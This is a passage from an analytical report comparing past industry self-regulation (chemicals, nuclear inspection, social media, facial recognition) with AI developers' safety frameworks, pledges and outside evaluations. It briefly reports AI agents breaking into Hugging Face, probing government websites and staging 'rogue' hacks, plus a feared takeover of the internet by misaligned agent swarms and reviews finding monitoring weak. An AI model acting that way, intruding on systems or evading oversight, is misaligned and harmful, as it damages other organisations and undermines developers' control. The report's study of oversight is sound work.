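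The law did not make people like the belts, and in the early 1980s only about one driver in seven wore one. Regulators had tried to increase belt use with a device that stopped many 1974 models from starting until the people in front buckled up. Drivers hated it so much that in 1974 Congress forbade regulators to require it. The device closely resembles an AI agent that asks permission before every command. Belt use rose substantially only after states began to require people to wear belts, starting with New York in 1984.

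By contrast, Boeing had a strong commercial reason to make its aircraft safer in the 1950s, because only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly. Major accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year to four or five by 1991, even though the number of flights had grown at least tenfold. Passengers feared crashes, whereas drivers tended to think that crashes happened to other people. Users of a flattering chatbot are probably more like drivers, in that they don't expect to be harmed themselves.

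### Chemical companies that policed themselves

A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Nash observes that trade associations impose environmental codes on their members only in industries that the public distrusts or thinks inherently unsafe. In 1989, the main American chemical association made one such code, Responsible Care, a condition of membership.

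The code covered more than 100 management practices, such as having a programme to reduce waste, but members chose their own targets and assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". During the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

The best-known test of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary environmental and safety program, is King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). It used public reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In the paper's main models, members improved more slowly than non-members.

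When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the effect was no longer statistically significant. That method can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. So the finding that members improved no faster than non-members is firmer than the finding that they improved more slowly. The industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members began improving faster after 1990 while members continued at about their earlier pace.

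A later study with data up to 2001, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the estimated increase set members' plants back by more than three years.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same two economists, found that the programme prevented accidents. Its main estimate is 2.99 fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. One plausible reason for the contrast with pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may kill its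 workers, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies may therefore have used the code to take steps that were already in their financial interest.

The association later changed its leadership, introduced penalties and, from 2005, required outside certification. King later wrote hopefully about these reforms in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business), reporting that members had become more likely to use management systems that reduce toxic waste. But *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions, and *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents. An inspector who checks that a company has a system for managing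 pollution isn't necessarily checking how much it pollutes. An AI developer's safety framework, its published rules for testing and safeguards, could have the same weakness if auditors check only that the developer followed its own procedures.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December, American nuclear operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls the arrangement unique because the companies oversee the institute but also gave it enough authority to press them for changes.

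Every two years, INPO sends about 20 people to each site, some from its own staff and others from rival companies. They spend two weeks there and then grade the plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out all the grades. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain the grade to the others at that meeting. INPO's budget in 2010 was $99 million for 104 reactors, almost $1 million per reactor.

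Besides embarrassment, badly run plants face higher insurance charges, because the companies' shared insurer sees the grades. An operator that left INPO would probably lose its insurance. If INPO finds serious problems, it can tell the federal regulator, which can close a plant. From 1984, INPO repeatedly warned Philadelphia Electric about its Peach Bottom plant, where staff had been sleeping on the job. The regulator ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel then condemned the company's plan to reopen it, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

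Emergency shutdowns have since become much rarer, and workers' collective exposure to radiation has fallen sharply. Experience, better equipment and stricter regulation also contributed, so nobody knows how much of the improvement is due to INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has complained that some inspections lacked rigour and that INPO depends on money from the companies it grades. The grades are confidential, so the public can't check them.

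Chemical companies and nuclear operators both knew that one company's disaster could ruin the others. Shared reputation alone was therefore not enough to make self-regulation work. King and Lenox suggest that the nuclear regulator made the difference, but also note that government regulation limited economic competition between nuclear operators. A utility that spent money on safety was unlikely to lose customers to a careless rival.

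Voluntary oversight that could not be enforced also failed in banking. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest American investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The commission's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after the banks had badly misjudged the risk of a fall in house prices.

### Social media feeds ranked by engagement

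Social media companies faced a problem similar to sycophancy, because they also designed software around users' immediate reactions. In 2018, Facebook began to rank posts by how many "meaningful social interactions", such as comments and reshares, they were likely to produce. An emoji reaction, including the angry face, already counted five times as much as a like. Facebook's researchers warned that the ranking rewarded outrage, according to internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked to the Wall Street Journal in 2021.

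Staff proposed changes, and Facebook adopted some of them for posts about politics and health. According to an internal memo from 2020, Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend one of these changes to other topics if it would materially reduce interactions, the measure that researchers had criticised.

When Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero in September 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and violent content and were just as active as before. The company had kept a weighting that brought it almost no benefit. AI developers may be making the same mistake with some forms of flattery, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that users did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot.

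Other changes would have cost Facebook more. During the 2020 election, academics working with the company gave some users a chronological feed, which critics had often recommended, instead of one ranked by predicted interest. Those users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, but over three months their political attitudes hardly changed and the new feed did little to reduce polarisation.

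Outsiders could not see the weights, so users could not reward a company for changing them and rivals could not verify its promises. Facebook also introduced temporary limits before the election, then lifted many of them. Any restraint lasted only as long as managers wanted, at least until lawsuits, and recently settlements, added an outside cost.

### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020, during protests over the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer, three technology companies stopped selling facial recognition to American police. IBM said it would no longer offer general-purpose facial recognition to any customer. Amazon announced a one-year pause, and Microsoft said it would wait for a national law. Researchers had already shown that commercial face-analysis programs made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men.

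The companies gave up little. IBM had a small facial recognition business, and one of Amazon's few publicly known police customers, a sheriff's office in Oregon, reportedly paid about $7 a month. Police could still buy the technology from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. Clearview, which had gathered billions of photographs from the internet, saw its business grow after the pauses.

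Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021, and Microsoft tightened its own ban in 2024. But the promises were narrower than they first sounded. In 2023, IBM won a contract worth about £55 million to build the British government a biometrics system that included facial recognition. In 2024, the Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project using Amazon's image-analysis software. Amazon denied that this broke its promise, which covered police use of facial recognition in criminal investigations.

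Congress did not pass the law that Amazon and Microsoft had asked for. Some cities banned police use of facial recognition, but New Orleans and Virginia relaxed their restrictions in 2022. The pauses probably did more to publicise the problem than to reduce how many faces police searched. In the two-firm game, pausing is like withholding a feature that the firm barely sells while its rival takes the market.

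### Conditions that recur

| Case | What people gave up | Was cheating visible? | What enforced restraint | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission secrecy, 1939 | Being first to publish | Yes, in print | Nothing | A few weeks |
| Fission secrecy, 1940 | Prompt credit | Yes, in print | Journal editors, wartime fear | Until government control |
| Recombinant DNA | Months of research | Mostly, on publication | Peers, then funders | Seven months, then rules |
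| Heritable editing | A small market | No, until births | Peers, later criminal law | One known breach, in 2018 |
| Responsible Care | Little, in practice | Emissions yes, effort no | Peer pressure, later audits | Since 1989, weakly |
| Nuclear inspection | Money and autonomy | Yes, to inspectors | Insurer and regulator | Since 1979 |
| Facebook's ranking | Some interactions | No | Management | While management chose |
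| Facial recognition | Few police sales | Partly | Publicity | Since 2020, with gaps |

The table omits Ford because the company was selling a safety feature, not withholding a dangerous one.

Restraint lasted best when everyone in a field needed something that a few institutions could withhold. Physicists needed journals, biologists needed grants, and nuclear operators needed insurance. A few journal editors could enforce a rule that Szilard had failed to negotiate with one laboratory at a time. Police who wanted facial recognition did not depend on any one supplier, so no seller could impose restraint by refusing to sell.

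The sacrifice was usually small, temporary or partly compensated. Breit's committee promised authors they would get credit later, and Szilard proposed extra pay for physicists without an established reputation who held back papers. Advocates rarely offer AI developers anything comparable. When a developer delays a feature for testing, evaluators could at least publicly recognize that the developer built it first.

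Voluntary restraint also required someone to notice cheating and be able to punish it. Outsiders could see chemical companies' emissions in a public database, but the companies' trade association did not punish members that polluted too much. The Chinese government could punish He Jiankui but learned of his experiment too late.

Fear often made agreement possible, but the fear usually faded. The biologists used the months after their letter to get rules from a funder with power over them. The companies that paused facial recognition also gave legislators time to pass a law, but legislators did not pass one. These are a few well-documented cases, and in most of them several conditions changed at once, so they can't show which condition matters most.

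### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Maas writes in a 2022 essay for Verfassungsblog that restraint seems to have been easier when a technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and nothing profitable to sell along the way. It also seems to have been easier when a single institution controlled the technology or the public disliked it. AI developers, by contrast, earn money from each model while they build the next, and several companies control the technology. Public dislike of AI has grown since 2022, but many of the people who worry about it also use it every day.

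Most scientists had no customers to lose, and nuclear operators had little reason to fear losing theirs, but a ChatGPT user can switch to Claude in a minute. Google could hold back its chatbot only until OpenAI released ChatGPT. The nuclear model therefore suits shared safety testing better than it suits promises to withhold features users want. A delay also sets an AI developer back further, because models are replaced so quickly. Berg's pause lasted seven months, while OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 in September 2026 and had released its successor by November.

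People disagree about when a friendly chatbot becomes harmful, whereas a meltdown is obvious. Cars and social media are therefore better precedents than Asilomar for chatbot flattery and companionship. The scientists' pauses are more relevant to pacing AI research, where the feared harm is a disaster that has not yet happened.

In some ways, AI developers should find restraint easier. There are far fewer frontier developers than the 26 companies that ran American nuclear plants in 2010, and their models can keep detailed records of what they do. Developers also depend on a few suppliers of computing power, which could act as gatekeepers as the journals and insurers did. But two of the largest suppliers, Google and Amazon, own stakes in Anthropic and sell AI models themselves, so they would lose money by restricting access.

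## AI developers' safety pledges under competition

AI developers held models back for safety reasons before any of them had written rules for doing so. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage in passable English, but published only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It released the other three over the next nine months, while OpenAI and several outside research groups studied how people might misuse the model and whether software could detect text it generated.

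OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model kept it from others for about six months. In August, two computer scientists from Brown University published a copy they had trained with roughly $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI lost no customers by waiting, because it had no product built on GPT-2. Critics accused it of using the danger as advertising.

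By 2021 Google had a chatbot called LaMDA, and two of the engineers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public try it. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives refused over safety and fairness concerns. The two men left and founded Character.AI, whose companion chatbots became popular with teenagers. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's leaders told staff that wrong answers would hurt Google's reputation more than a start-up's.

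Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google still opened Bard to the public in March 2023. Bloomberg reported that some employees who had tested it had asked the company not to. In the two-firm game, h was as large as Google had feared, but ChatGPT's launch had shown that s might be larger.

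### How a safety framework works

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Nine more companies signed later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, made a more demanding promise. Each company would publish a safety framework and would not develop or release a model whose severe risks it could not keep below the framework's thresholds.

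Under a framework, a developer first names an ability, called a capability threshold, that would make a model dangerous, then tests new models for it. If a model has the ability or might have it, the developer must put particular safeguards in place, and someone decides whether training or release can go ahead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous answers, payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and protection against theft of the model's weights. A designated staff member, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves the relevant decisions.

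The tests turned out to be harder to interpret than Anthropic had expected. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models become available before such studies finish. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company more anxious to launch could decide from the same results that its model had not reached the threshold.

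OpenAI's version, the Preparedness Framework, has two main capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, so reaching this level can interrupt research as well as a launch.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to check that loosening its rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

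If terrorists can already get help from one chatbot, a second adds little danger, but only if the first is as capable and as easy to obtain. Developers in Polborn's model match the most reckless developer for much the same reason.

The clause limits OpenAI's losses from being careful, but it gives developers little reason to be careful. Threats of retaliation can sustain cooperation in a repeated game, but this one would be weak, because a rival that skips its bioweapons filters loses almost nothing if OpenAI weakens its filters too. Retaliation would do more harm to a rival that releases a companion chatbot, since OpenAI could release its own and compete for the same users.

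Google DeepMind had set a broader condition two months earlier, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. This left open whether Google DeepMind would apply the safeguards at all, whereas OpenAI started from a requirement and set out steps for relaxing it.

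Anthropic widened its exception over time. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, let it loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing towards imminent catastrophe. By October 2024, a footnote allowed it to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026, it rebuilt the policy around what its rivals do.

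### What Anthropic dropped and what it added

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) required it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from a more ambitious list of what it thinks every developer should do. The strictest safeguards are now recommendations because Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

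Anthropic gave several reasons. The ambiguous tests made it hard to persuade outsiders that a threshold mattered. The federal government had moved towards promoting AI and away from regulating it. One company might also be unable to implement some of the safeguards alone. The research institute RAND says that nobody can currently achieve the level of security that could stop the most capable state hackers, and that achieving it will probably take help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

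Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen". In Gan's model, by contrast, a developer that slowed down alone still reduced the danger, though it lost a lot by doing so.

In place of the old promise, an appendix contains conditional commitments, which are promises to hold back that depend on what rivals do.

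| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Would it delay a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly leads, and no competitor will soon catch up | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall safety | Yes, until it has caught up |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

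Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that are dramatically speeding up AI progress. In the second situation, one careless developer is enough to release Anthropic from its promise. If Anthropic had four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, the chance that all four could do so would be only 41%. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each competitor, which they may not want to provide.

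The revision added disclosure requirements. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, explaining what its models can do, what protects against misuse and how much risk remains. In some circumstances it must also let independent experts review the report. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding", and grades its own progress. In April, the trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board gained the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also clarified that month that it might still pause in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

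### Do companies do what they promised?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on the 2023 commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

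The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple scored lowest at 13%. The top six were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on safety practices. The other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership may not explain the higher scores, because the forum's members are also the companies with the most money and public attention.

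Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing safety information with the government. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, which attracts no customers. Eleven got zero, and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9%, but the lower figure fits the company scores they describe.) Some secrecy is reasonable, since publishing every security measure would help thieves.

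These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that protects its weights but publishes nothing gets a zero. A company can also get credit for a good practice while contradicting it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, despite the chatbot rules that Reuters later revealed. The study also did not test whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, and companies may have been doing much of this before committing to it.

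Wang and colleagues recommended promises that are precise, suited to each company's business and publicly verifiable. The audits in the White House Accord of September 2026, another set of voluntary commitments, go some way towards public verification.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, asks experts to grade developers' overall safety practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies got grades in the D range. The grades measure the quality of those practices, so they can't show whether companies kept the 2023 promises.

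### Outsiders check Anthropic's risk reports

METR, an outside evaluator, has reviewed parts of both of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automating AI research. Anthropic then planned changes to the public version. The review improved the report's argument, but that doesn't by itself make a model safer.

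Anthropic's August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

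If AI models are safe because they are weak, anyone relying on a developer's safety pledge has reason to worry, because competition is steadily making the models more capable. Each improvement makes them less safe unless the safeguards improve too.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as fairly lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic provided much more non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It could still redact confidential material, but METR could tell readers when it had. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

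The August report also disclosed failures that outsiders might never have found. Such failures can break a company's safety promises without anyone intending it. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, notes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers that the company had not noticed earlier and that affected its assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists others, including unmonitored agents with unrestricted access to sensitive resources, and training that put grading pressure on models' written reasoning, which developers try to avoid.

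### Pledges that cost something

Anthropic switched on its stricter protections for the relevant models in May 2025, and credits the policy with pushing it to develop better ones. Classifiers were a real expense, but Anthropic says it could put the protections in place alone "at reasonable costs".

OpenAI's framework led to a more expensive decision in August 2026. On 7 August, the company determined that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Without waiting for proof, OpenAI decided to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

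The slowdown soon went beyond Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) confirms that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of Astra workloads could not resume until they met new security rules. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". The expanded monitoring also needed extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used when running.

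The framework was only part of the reason OpenAI acted. OpenAI cited both the evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, and it had paused some research immediately after the break-in. It also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Before the summer, it had monitored the training and internal use it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model could use tools. The framework did not prevent the break-in, but it gave OpenAI a threshold for acting when the evidence about Astra arrived.

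OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks while it was under financial pressure. According to Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, investors were disappointed that its second-quarter revenue had grown only 18% from the first quarter, to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion. OpenAI's operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Some online commentators suspected that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse to pause a training run that was going badly. Outsiders couldn't rule this out, but Altman said that a new model was still coming soon and that the pause would delay later ones. OpenAI would also have had less reason to rebuild its research systems and devote computing power to monitors if safety were only an excuse.

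Anthropic at first declined to pause as OpenAI had. It said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than three weeks later, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had temporarily paused some advanced training. OpenAI paused again in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

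Two close rivals paused some training within weeks of each other, without an agreement or proof that every competitor was doing the same. This weakens the claim that competition prevents any developer from stopping alone. But the pauses were partial and temporary, and they followed embarrassing intrusions into other organisations' systems, which had made it harder to continue unchanged. No frontier developer is yet known to have stopped for long because of a danger that only its own tests had detected.

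### Do pledges bend, or do they build something?

Critics of voluntary frameworks can point to a pattern of developers changing their promises shortly before they would apply. Much of the evidence is in Anthropic's own changelog. In March 2025, the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before developing models at the level below. On 14 May, it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee intent on stealing a model, from the threats its next level of security had to stop. It activated that level the same month. Nine months later, it dropped the commitment to pause.

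The company gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. It argued that the insider exclusion made little difference to the dangers in question, because few employees could steal a model and the greater risk was a trick that let many users get past the filters. Rules written in 2023 for models that did not yet exist were bound to need revision. But the company itself decides when to revise the rules it has to obey, and it does so while competitors are catching up.

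The other reading is that frameworks create tests, staff and expectations that outlast any one promise. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own, and that some companies have since built similar bioweapons classifiers. The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic caused this, because governments were also asking for such policies. California, New York and the European Union later drew on the frameworks when they began requiring developers to publish such documents. OpenAI's slowdown over Astra also supports this reading.

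Both readings fit the record because they concern different kinds of promise. Anthropic weakened its promise to stop, which could make it fall behind the leading developers, but strengthened its promises to publish and to accept review, which took staff time and caused some embarrassment. Advocates can therefore expect competing companies to accept inspection more readily than restraint. Inspection still helps, because conditional promises work only if each company can find out what the others are doing. But a law that only requires a developer to follow its own framework is no stricter than the latest version the developer has published.

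### Flattery and dependence fall outside

Most safety frameworks cover catastrophic misuse, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, and loss of control over AI systems. Anthropic says its policy focuses on catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to its usage rules and research on social effects. A chatbot may make thousands of users more dependent or more deluded, each in a private conversation, without ever reaching a threshold written for a single disaster.

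OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its framework introduced the clause on rivals and removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. Nine days later, OpenAI began rolling out the HH update. Keeping the category probably wouldn't have stopped that update, because a test of whether a model can change people's minds may not detect a model that agrees with whatever they already think. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, but aimed it at models that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

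Rules about flattery usually appear in documents that describe how a model should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Microsoft published its own 37-page draft in September 2026 and expects it to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, Microsoft's AI must never resist correction or shutdown and must communicate in ways people can understand. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that any violation would count as a failure, a rule the company hopes will discourage models from doing dangerous things to finish a task.

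That rule addresses a commercial temptation, since customers mostly judge an agent by whether it finishes the job. But a code for the model's behaviour doesn't commit the company to delaying a launch if training fails to produce that behaviour. Microsoft said it would start training models on the code after six weeks of public comment. The code's rules on shutdown were already firm, but Microsoft was still asking the public how its AI should treat someone in a sensitive state.

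## Agreements among rivals to hold back

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it feared being the only company to pause. An agreement among rivals could remove that fear by making each company's restraint depend on the others'. In the second half of 2026, the leading developers proposed, endorsed or signed several such plans. They have let inspectors in but have not yet agreed on a limit.

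### What a working agreement contains

Suppose five developers want to keep romantic companion chatbots away from teenagers. Their agreement must define the forbidden action precisely enough for a stranger to tell whether a company had done it. A promise to "act responsibly with young users" would be too vague to stop anyone. The agreement must also specify how many companies have to join before it binds any of them. Someone must be able to discover cheating, and any company that cheats must lose something by it. Finally, the agreement must say what members may do if a company that never joined takes their customers.

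In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty set dates and percentages for cutting named chemicals, and took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Members reported their production and trade every year, and a country that broke the rules could lose privileges under the treaty. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, which made staying out expensive. AI developers can copy most of this design, but they can't keep a rival's product out of a market.

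### A promise that waits for the others

In the two-firm game, each firm earns 50 if both withhold the companion feature and 40 if both ship it, but a firm that withholds alone earns 30. Suppose each firm can sign a conditional commitment that binds it only if the other signs too.

| | Rival signs | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Firm signs | 50 / 50 | 40 / 40 |
| Firm refuses | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 |

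Signing can only help a firm, because the promise takes effect only if the rival signs too. If the rival refuses, the firm ships the feature as it would have done anyway, so it doesn't risk ending up with 30.

Each firm still has a reason to cheat, because secretly shipping after both have signed earns it 60 instead of 50. To deter cheating, the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught must exceed 10. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must be more than 20.

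With more firms, it matters how many must join. Suppose there are five, and each one that ships takes business worth 20 in total from those that withhold.

| Firms withholding | Each earns | Each firm that ships earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | – |
| 4 | 45 | 60 |
| 3 | 36.7 | 60 |
| 0 | – | 40 |

If four of the five firms hold back, they do better than if everyone shipped, even though the fifth exploits them. If only three hold back, they do worse. Requiring all five to agree gives every firm a veto. Requiring only four removes the veto, but then every firm would prefer to be the one that refuses. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safety is close to a unanimous agreement, because it depends on every competitor at the frontier.

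### The plans of July and September

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body for AI modelled on self-regulation in finance. The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that inspects brokers, writes rules for them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Expulsion is a serious threat because the law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to belong. Without a similar law, a developer could leave an AI standards body as soon as its rules became expensive to follow.

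Dario Amodei followed on 12 September with a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued for slowing down because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

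Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Current models show many of the faults that researchers need to study, so Amodei now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

| Step in Amodei's plan | Response in September | Position in early December |
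|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at each frontier developer | Anthropic committed itself, and Altman said OpenAI would follow | METR staff at work inside Anthropic |
| Common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies | General approval from rivals | No common limit |
| Agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's | Left to governments | A US–China hotline for reporting incidents |

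Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Altman called them a "great idea". Musk's three-word reply did not commit his company to anything.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. That is true of bringing in evaluators, because any company can let them into its own offices. But limits on speed require companies to agree with each other, and Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

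### Inspectors with company laptops

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they judge. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices, but that Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive findings.

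It soon used that right. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

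Readers who want to check METR's reasoning are missing much of the information they would need. An agreement among rivals requires less disclosure, because its members mainly need to know whether each company is keeping its promise. An evaluator could tell OpenAI that Anthropic had kept to an agreed limit without revealing how Anthropic trains its models. For that to work, the companies would have to write promises specific enough for the evaluator to say yes or no to whether each was kept, and let it report a breach immediately.

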